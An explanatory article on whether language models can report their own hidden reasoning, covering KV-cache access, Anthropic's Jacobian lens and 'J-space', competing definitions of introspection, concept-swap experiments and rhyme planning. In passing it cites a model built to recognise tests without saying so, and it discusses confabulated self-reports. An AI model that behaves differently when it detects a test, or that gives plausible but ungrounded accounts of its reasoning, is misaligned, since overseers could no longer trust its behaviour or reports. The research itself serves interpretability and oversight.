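# Asking a language model to report its own hidden reasoning

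## What a model computes without writing it down, and what it means to ask

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it continues with "8". A person would almost certainly think of a spider before answering, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Unwritten intermediate steps like this one are the model's hidden reasoning, and a self-report is a statement the model makes about them when someone asks. Self-reports are easy to get but hard to evaluate, because a statement like "I was thinking of a spider" could come from the computation that produced the "8", or it could be a plausible story that happens to be right.

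*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses "spider" as an intermediate step, rather than just recalling a memorized answer to a familiar question. Researchers used a tool that lists the words an internal state disposes the model to say, and found "spider" at intermediate stages of the computation. When they replaced the spider part of that state with the corresponding ant part and left the rest alone, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". The same kind of replacement redirected the answer in 70% of trials on a set of 50 two-step questions, and in 54% of trials with the smaller Haiku 4.5. So the answer does depend on the hidden step, at least in most cases of this type.

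### Where "spider" is when nobody writes it

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token position and passes this list through a stack of layers. Before the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and here "8" scores highest. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The list at a position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel for the network's components. In this example, the model represents "spider"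 as a pattern in the activations of the middle layers.

The last token of the prompt, "is", carries no information about webs or legs, so the network has to bring that information in from other positions. It does this through attention. At each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value from the activation at every position. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the intuition that the query encodes what information to look for, the key encodes what information is available, and the value encodes the information passed on. The network compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of its position's value the network adds to the current activation. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately. A layer's output is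 therefore the old activation, plus what attention brought in from the text so far, plus what the MLP computed from the sum of those two.

A model can carry out several steps in one pass. Opus 4.5 wrote only 49 in response to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", but the Claude study found 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top of the readout at successively later layers, in the same order as the steps of the calculation.

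In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering: the animal that spins webs is a spider, spiders have eight legs, so the answer is 8. Anyone can now read the token "spider", and every later forward pass takes it as input. The written chain is not necessarily a record of the hidden reasoning, because each of its tokens comes from a forward pass with its own unwritten steps, which the text may not include. A user who asks about hidden reasoning is asking about those unwritten steps.

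### Before, during or after

A model asked about its reasoning before it does a task can only predict that reasoning. If a user asks how it would count the legs, no spider activation for that task exists yet.

Asking the question in advance and collecting the report later creates another problem, because the question changes what the model computes. The Claude study shows this with a short passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked before the passage only for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the readouts over the passage. When it was asked instead for the next word's part of speech, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical fact in both cases.

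Asking the model to name the animal before it gives the number of legs turns the hidden step into a written one. The model can then use the written word "spider" to compute "8", so the report becomes part of how it reaches the answer, and the user no longer learns whether the model would have used "spider" without being asked.

Asking afterwards avoids both problems, because the model has already written the "8" and no later question can alter the computation behind it. But it is unclear whether the model can still access anything from that computation to base its report on.

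### What remains after the answer

A common claim is that a language model discards everything it computed for a token except the token itself, so any later statement about the computation must be a guess based on the transcript. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give a more careful version in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They suggest that one could think of the model as a new instance at each turn, with the conversation so far as its input. They worry that a report about something earlier in the conversation might then not come from a single entity, so they keep each of their own examples within one response.

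The claim is wrong about how these networks run. To avoid recomputing them, the software that generates text stores the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer in the KV cache. When the user asks which animal the model had in mind, attention at the new positions reads from this cache, including the entries from positions where "spider" was active. A later report can therefore draw on these stored activations as well as the written text.

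Deleting the cached activations doesn't lose them permanently, because running the same text through the same model produces them again. Attention only reaches backwards, so a later token cannot alter the activations at earlier positions. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the cache changed the output of six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the top-scoring token, and the outputs matched token for token. Starting afresh is therefore harmless as long as the same model processes the same text. It does matter if a different model takes over the transcript, since that model computes its own activations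 over words it never produced.

A model's stored activations seem to hold information that its words don't. In *MEMENTO* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model writes a summary after each block of reasoning, and the software then hides the block from attention. Only the summary's text remains, along with the keys and values that the model computed while the block was still visible. When the researchers discarded those keys and values and recomputed them from the prompt and summaries alone, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell by 15 percentage points, even though the summaries' wording was unchanged. The test was small and the model had been trained to work from summaries, but the direction of the result is hard to explain if only words carry over. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers planted a concept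 in the stored activations of an earlier turn, stopped interfering before asking about it, and still saw the answer shift.

The model's access to the store is limited. The blogger nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers* compares the network to a program with one block of memory per layer, where each block has a cell for every position. To compute a new token, the network goes through the blocks in order and reads each one once. If an earlier position stored something 80% of the way up the stack, the network can read it only at that point, when few layers remain to process it. Several layers remain to turn a middle-layer state like "spider" into a word, but a result that forms only in the last layers should be much harder to report.

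Some models also restrict many layers to a sliding window of recent tokens, which leaves fewer direct routes from a distant state to the present. Google's Gemma 3-4B does this in 29 of its 34 layers, according to Qasim and colleagues. These architectural facts show only that a path exists, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses it for a particular report.

### Four sources of a true report

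Suppose the model has answered "8", the user asks how it got there, and the model writes: "I identified the animal as a spider, and spiders have eight legs." The sentence is true. It could have come about in any of these ways:

- Reading the earlier state. Attention picks up the stored activations from the positions where "spider" was active, and the later layers put them into words.
- Re-derivation. The phrase "the animal that spins webs" is still in the text, so the model works out afresh which animal that is. It would do the same for a user who had asked that and nothing else. The earlier spider activation contributes nothing.
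- Inference from its own text. The transcript shows a question about a web-spinning animal and the answer "8". From these the model concludes what the middle step must have been, as any other reader of the transcript could.
- General knowledge of how such tasks are done. The training data contain a great many explanations in which someone identifies the animal and then recalls its legs. The model produces the standard explanation, with the standard animal in it.

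The wording gives no clue as to which of these happened. Nor does accuracy, since all four are accurate here.

In practice, a single report can combine reading an internal state with inferring or guessing the answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) considers how a model could tell whether it had meant to write a certain word. It might use the raw input to recompute what it would have written, or it might consult the "intention" it had already computed. Lindsey notes a spectrum between the two, because attention can pick up a representation at any stage of completion. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect that something in their processing is unusual and then make up what it was.

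The four differ in how the report responds to a change in the hidden state. Suppose researchers swap spider for ant in the model's activations while it answers, so that it writes "6". They then stop interfering, leave the stored activations as they are, and ask which animal the model had in mind. A report that reads the earlier state should name an ant. Re-derivation gives "spider" because the prompt still mentions webs, and general knowledge gives the same answer. If the model infers its answer from the text, it has to reconcile webs with the number six, and might name an insect or treat the "6" as a mistake.

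Re-derivation and general knowledge gave correct reports in the original case only because the model had done the ordinary thing. This is a serious weakness because people most want a self-report when the model may have done something else. A report is grounded if the state it describes causes it, so that changing the state changes the report. A plausible account without that causal link is a confabulation, even if it is correct.

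### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about which of these routes count as "introspection". Two definitions are common, and both concern functional access to internal states and leave aside whether models have experiences.

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. They call this conception lightweight because it does not require the access to be immediate or private. Their leading example concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is and that the model cannot access directly. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals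 on Earth and answered LOW. At a high setting, it wrote of relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from that style. Its judgement wasn't always right, and they offer the case as a conceptual illustration, with no measured success rate. They don't count a model's account of how it composed a poem as introspective, because imitation of human accounts explains it better.

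In the spider example, a report counts as introspection under this definition if the model reads the earlier state. A report inferred from the model's own text also counts, provided the inference depends on the "8", because the spider state caused the "8". A report based on general knowledge doesn't count. Re-derivation is harder to classify. The prompt causes both the old spider activation and the new one, but the old one doesn't influence the report, so the report doesn't count as introspection about what the model *was* computing. However, Comșa and Shanahan also describe introspection in terms of the model's internal activity at the time of the report, which includes the new spider activation. The same report therefore seems to count as introspection about what the model is computing *now*.

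Lindsey sets a stricter standard, with four criteria. First, the model's description of its state must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different had the state been different. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to say so fails this criterion. Third, the state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already produced. This rules out a model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has jailbroken it. The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires that the model register something about its own state before or while it reports, and that the report derive from this. Lindsey gives the example of a model whose neurons researchers stimulate so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about" and then says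 "love" because of that tendency. The report meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, because nothing in the model recognised the thought before it produced the word.

Of the four sources, only reading the earlier state can meet Lindsey's criteria. Re-derivation and general knowledge fail on grounding, at least for reports about the earlier computation. Inference from text fails on internality, and this is where Lindsey most plainly disagrees with Comșa and Shanahan. Song and colleagues had already objected, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), that the causal definition counts a model's reading of its own transcript as introspection even where another model or a human could draw the same conclusion. Lindsey reports this objection and finds Song and colleagues' alternative definition more compelling. It requires a process more reliable than any that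 an outsider without special knowledge could run with the same amount of computation or less.

Reading the earlier state isn't necessarily enough either. If the user asks "Which animal did you have in mind?", a stored spider activation can directly produce the word "spider", as in the "love" case. Lindsey avoids this by asking questions that can't be answered correctly just by outputting the stored concept. The correct answer to "Did your answer depend on an animal that nobody had named?" is "yes", which a spider activation has no particular tendency to produce. This is still only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, and Lindsey says that the experiments do not demonstrate it directly.

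In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think that correct answers alone could never demonstrate introspection. Every computation in a transformer uses hidden states, and nobody concludes from a model's ability to classify the sentiment of a review that it introspects on its sentiment representations. Their example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes some threshold. The rule could be highly reliable, and the activation would really cause the report, but the model would not be monitoring its state as such. They argue that distinguishing such a rule from introspection requires experiments in which the two mechanisms would produce different reports, and eventually evidence about how the network is organised inside. For someone who only wants to know whether the model went through "spider", accuracy and grounding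 would be enough.

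## How an internal state becomes available for report

A later token can draw on everything the model has stored about earlier ones, but much of that information never appears in the model's output. For instance, when a model continues a text with lines of about equal width, it tracks the number of characters in the current line without mentioning the count. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), the source of the spider and ant experiment, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present evidence about what separates the states a model can report from those it only uses. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines *verbalizable* information as information the model does not output but could output if asked.

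Gurnee and colleagues argue that the states a model can put into words make up a small part of its activations, and that the model also relies on this part for flexible reasoning. To test this, they needed a way to find such states without asking the model.

### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to activations from earlier layers. W_U is the fixed matrix that scores every token after the last layer. The method works only if earlier layers represent a concept the same way the last layer does, which is roughly true near the end of the network and false further back. For one question with the hidden steps "color" and "Mars", the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers where the new method already gave readable words.

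The new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts by measuring how activations in the middle of the network affect those at the last layer. A small change to one number in h_ℓ,t, the activation at layer ℓ and position t, passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last-layer activation h_final,t′ at every position t′ from t onward. For tiny changes, the shift is proportional to the change. The Jacobian matrix, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, has a row for each number in h_final,t′ and a column for each number in h_ℓ,t, and each entry is the rate at which the first changes with the second.

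The researchers computed Jacobians on a thousand texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer, which they need to compute only once for each model. To read an activation, they multiply it by its layer's matrix instead of running the remaining layers. Then they apply the model's usual last steps: a normalization that rescales the result, the matrix W_U, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

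lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The words at the top of the resulting list are those the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

Averaging over many texts is essential because some of a pattern's effects depend on the text. In the prompt about legs, the spider pattern raises the score of "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would tie the pattern to "8" as well as to "spider". In a text about a haunted house, the same pattern would raise the scores of other words. But across texts it makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point, so averaging preserves that effect and weakens the others. A lens built from only ten texts beat the logit lens at recovering known intermediate steps. It also beat the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction. On the Mars question, the tuned lens showed the answer,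 "red", from about a third of the way up the network and so hid the steps that led to it.

The lens also gives each token its own direction, the token's row v in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Ignoring normalization, adding a small change δ to the activation raises the token's score on average by the inner product of δ and v. A change of fixed size therefore has the most effect when it points along v. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this still holds after averaging over many texts, because the effects are linear and their average equals the effect of the average matrix. Researchers can use the same vector to read a concept, by checking how strongly the activation points along v, and to push the model towards that concept, by adding v to the activation.

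The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so one could build any activation by combining enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such combination to it, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

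### Exchanging one concept for another

A word in the readout might be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, the researchers exchange it for another word and see whether the output follows. For spider and ant, they put the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. This gives the two weights with which the vectors together best reproduce the activation h. Simple inner products wouldn't do, because the vectors for spider and ant overlap and each would pick up part of the other. They then exchange the weights and add only the difference to the activation:

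h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ(c) is c with its two entries swapped. If the weights are 5 for spider and 1 for ant, the operation subtracts four times the spider vector and adds four times the ant vector. The component orthogonal to both vectors doesn't change.

A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. The researchers wrote questions that apply different operations to the same item, such as asking for the capital, language or continent of France, and made the same France-to-China swap in each. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps like this produced the right answer for the new item in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The number swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the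 J-space, or because it represents them in a form that doesn't line up with the vectors for number tokens.

### Whether reports run through the J-space

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said "Soccer". When they replaced the model's representation of soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They acknowledge that this result is partly built into the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. It would be more informative to know whether the model also has a representation of soccer outside the J-space that could produce the report just as well.

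To answer it, they first obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, built from the best 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps over fourteen categories, always choosing a target that was not already among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping the J-space component moved the target into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves.

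Even that 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back in, the effect of the remainder fell to zero. Most of what the model represents about soccer therefore does almost nothing to make it name soccer. Some of the gap follows from how the lens picks its vectors, but the lens was not used to make the concept vectors, and the other 93% could have had a larger effect.

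In the sport test, the model is about to say the word anyway, so a second experiment separates the state from the report. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" at the tokens of the user's message, and asked what it detected. The model named the concept in most trials. It didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the planted state affected the output mainly when the model was naming the thought. The model seems to be reporting an earlier state, although the correct answer is still the planted word itself, as in Lindsey's "love" example. The experiment shows that the model can name the state, but not whether it recognised the state as its own.

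The same study found a small group of attention heads that appears to carry reportable content from where it arises to where the model is asked about it. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Using only the model's weights, the researchers ranked the heads in the middle layers by how strongly and faithfully they copy J-lens vectors between positions, and selected the top 1%. When they switched these heads off, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept dropped from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

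### What the model uses without naming it

The character count shows that a state can guide behaviour without being in the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages with regular line breaks and set it three tasks. They then repeated each task, swapping any count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties at every position. The results for one passage were as follows.

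| Task | Number tokens in the J-lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Unchanged |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

In each of eleven passages, the model broke lines correctly without any sign of the count in the J-space. When it had to state the count, or use it for an unusual purpose such as finding a first letter, the number appeared there and the answer depended on it.

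The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because the J-space contained no count for the swap to alter. An experiment using passages whose language was not named avoids this problem. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task, so there was always something to swap. After the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French. It also changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and from the peseta to the franc when asked for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when told to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. Across eight passages, the reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection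 hardly changed.

The swap in this experiment covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on the unaltered passage. But the line-length swap covered every position, and together the two results are reasonable evidence that routine text prediction does not need the J-space copy of a fact.

In the paired-question test, adjective-related words appeared over a passage only when the model had to name the part of speech. Similarly, "past" never appeared in the readouts when the model continued a story in the past tense, but it did when the question was about when the events took place. Dialect, register, grammatical number and tone behaved in much the same way. For example, the model could continue a British-spelled passage with "colour" without the dialect's name in its J-space.

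The J-space can also hold a label that doesn't fit the text. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose sharply in the readouts. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen property from activations, to detect real Python code, and removed the probe's J-space component. The modified probe responded strongly to real Python but barely responded to the instruction. The reverse happened with verb tense. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated the tense probe, while "past" ranked far down in the J-lens readout. A self-report could therefore reflect the J-space accurately and still name something that the prompt had suggested but the rest of the model's processing did not support.

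An automatic computation may therefore be unavailable for report until a question makes it available, and making it available may change it. Suppose a user asks how long a line was and the model correctly answers "46". The model might have retrieved the count it used to break the line, or it might have counted again because of the question. The experiment cannot show which happened, because it compared separate runs with different tasks. A question placed before a passage can also change what the J-space contains over the passage, whereas one placed afterwards can only bring the count into the J-space at later positions.

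Gurnee and colleagues also say that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will engage the J-space or run automatically, and that they have not identified the mechanism that lets a representation in. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, and tested the model on fourteen tasks. Performance barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text, but dropped sharply on translation, summarization, analogies and two-step questions. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but removing the vectors lowered performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

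### One fact stored in two forms

A fact can also be present in the activations without influencing the answer to a direct question about it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how the open model Qwen3-32B handles lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read Alice's trait from the tokens about Alice and also from the tokens about Bob. The model stores these two copies along largely unrelated directions, one for the person under discussion and one for the person before.

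To see which copy of the information about Alice's trait the model uses, researchers ran two versions of a list, one where Alice is tall and one where she is funny. They then moved activations from the "tall" run into the "funny" run and asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall. Replacing the activations on Alice's tokens shifted the model towards "yes", but replacing those on Bob's tokens, which also carry information about Alice's trait, had almost no effect. The model also didn't use the copy on Bob's tokens when it had to name the tall character.

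The model used the second copy to answer "Who came after Alice?", and changing that copy could make the model report that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. So whether the copy affects an answer depends on the kind of question.

In the patched run, Alice's own tokens still encoded that she was funny, so the test shows which copy the model uses when the two disagree, not necessarily a limit on what it *can* report. Bogdan and Lindsey found some evidence for such a limit using sentences that push two facts onto the same token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Asked who did what, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly handled the combined version, so newer models may have a way around the problem.

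Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with the J-space, but it is only a parallel, since Bogdan and Lindsey used probes and patching in a different model. Both also co-wrote the J-space paper. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a model can report a fact just because a probe finds it in the model's activations.

### How deep and how large the J-space is

The J-space operates in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers show little except the next token. Several statistics, such as how long a concept stays at the top of the readout across tokens, also change at about these depths. However, the researchers computed them all with the lens, which might work badly in early layers.

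They therefore ran a check that does not use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's name with a numerical blend of two names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. This suggests that the lower edge of the band marks a real change in the model, although it doesn't prove that earlier layers contain nothing the model can report.

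At a typical position in the band, about 25 J-lens vectors are active, and together they explain less than 10% of the activation's variance. They aren't necessarily 25 separate thoughts, because one word can activate several related vectors. After the model read the single word "shark" in a list, its readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. When a list of animals turned into a list of colours, the animals disappeared almost at once from the readout at the current position. Their earlier activations remained in the cache, so a later question could still lead the model back to them.

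A concept's role also depends on its depth within the band. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a country, such as one mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and told it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the concept of France in the late part of the band made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in the early part barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. A concept's J-space representation can therefore keep the concept out of the answer, so its presence doesn't mean that the model is about to say it.

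### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To partly fix this, Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens from activations collected on passages written to lead up to each of about 12,700 words. It recovers longer words much better, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer without the steps before it.

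Some readouts also make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a one-token name, or their own failure to understand the readouts. In comments on the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models*, readers who tried the tool also described strange words, mainly in early layers, that seemed unrelated to the topic.

A more basic limit is that the readout is an unstructured list. For the sentence "The dog chased the cat", it could show "dog", "cat" and "chase", but not who chased whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space holds such roles in some other way. Interventions there did not change how models assigned roles, although control interventions worked as expected. In two of three models, however, pushing along the same directions had a narrow effect on the models' statements about roles. If this result holds more widely,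 a direction can influence a model's statement about a relation without being what the model uses to work out that relation. A report that follows such a direction would not be grounded in the way it first appears.

### Outside commentary and tests on other models

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain consists of many specialised processors, and a person can report information once a shared system has broadcast it to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, call the J-space a landmark finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and agree that much of its resemblance to a global workspace is real. They discussed the work with the Anthropic team while the team was developing its paper, and some of the paper's experiments address their objections, so their opinion is informed but not independent.

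They initially doubted whether information enters the J-space all at once, as it does in the human workspace, but new analyses, including the one of blended countries, persuaded them that it largely does. They also thought 25 concepts was far too many compared with the three or four items of human working memory, until the list experiments suggested that the J-space holds a handful of coherent ideas. A remaining difference is that the brain can keep a thought going in loops of activity, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once per token and can continue a thought only through later tokens.

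Dehaene and Naccache's most relevant point for self-report is that people have a workspace and still invent explanations for their own behaviour. In choice-blindness experiments, for example, people fail to notice that the outcome isn't the one they chose. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that language models have the same weakness, though they say the evidence isn't yet sufficient. They cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. Still, the J-space could make a result available for report but not the method that produced it.

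Anthropic ran its main experiments on its Claude models but released code for applying the lens to open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* walks through a small reproduction on an open model. The project *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on a single Mac, using Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians matched a separate numerical estimate to within about 1 to 2%, so the calculation doesn't depend on Anthropic's code. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied the lens to a model that can recognise a test without saying so. That study took the 38 to 92% band of layers directly from the Claude results, so it doesn't independently confirm the band.

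The clearest failure to reproduce a result comes from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which repeated many of the causal tests on models that send each activation through the same layers several times. One test checked whether asking about a concept makes it appear in the readout, as the paired questions did in Claude. Asking made no difference in any of the models. However, the concepts also ranked no higher than matched words that had no reason to appear, so the lens may have failed to find them in these models. If so, the test cannot show whether a question would have made them appear. The evidence that a question can make a hidden property reportable therefore still comes mainly from Claude, and anyone who relies on it for another model would need to run the paired-question test on that model first.

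## Asking about a planned rhyme

Rhyming verse is a good way to test self-reports. If a model has chosen the last word of a line before writing the first one, that choice is hidden reasoning, and the finished line shows what it was. A user could stop the model at the line break and ask which word it has in mind. But the model may have nothing to report yet, because a model that writes one token at a time could also start the line without an ending in mind and look for a rhyme when it gets there.

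### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence that a model can plan a rhyme comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is inactive most of the time and often stands for something a person can recognise, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had contributed to the final word. An important part of the contribution came from the newline token between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end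 of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line.

This kind of tracing describes the imitation network, so the researchers checked it by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote lines ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

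The plan also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", and without them the comparison disappeared. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, the model with "green" injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green," which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to its last word. One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "a timid hare", so the injected feature may carry some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

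Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. They don't know whether the model had a plan in the other half that their tool missed, or had no plan. They also chose their case studies from the roughly one quarter of prompts they tried where the method worked. The couplet therefore shows that a model can have a specific word ready at the line break, but not how often this happens.

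*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a second example. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and the Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Both endings rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the wording but kept the rhyme.

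The experiment covers only one couplet, and because the researchers made the swap at every token position, it doesn't show where the model stores the plan. But it adds to the rabbit case because the plan showed up in the J-space, which the model's reports seem to depend on. This makes it more likely that recent Claude models, at least, can truthfully report a planned rhyme.

Anthropic has since built another tool, the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion*, the tool indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The evidence again came from a tool's reading of the model, and nobody had asked the model what it was planning.

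### Which other models plan their rhymes

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's internals, so they have looked for similar plans in models with public weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of these models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each rhyme family, such as the words that rhyme with "light", they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines. The difference between two families' averages gave them a direction from one rhyme to the other. They added this direction to the model's activations at a single token at the end of a new first line.

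The second line usually changed to fit the new rhyme. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one.

This doesn't prove that the models plan, because a model that improvises also looks up the rhyme sound at the end of the line, so altering that sound would change its rhyme too. Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word with nothing to rhyme with. All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been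 written under steering, they chose words from the new rhyme family at similar rates. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan rhymes, though the smaller of these do so less strongly.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more sceptical. They distinguish forward planning, where an internal state causes a specific later word or concept, from backward planning, where that state also shapes the words leading up to it. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they steered it towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their definition of forward planning.

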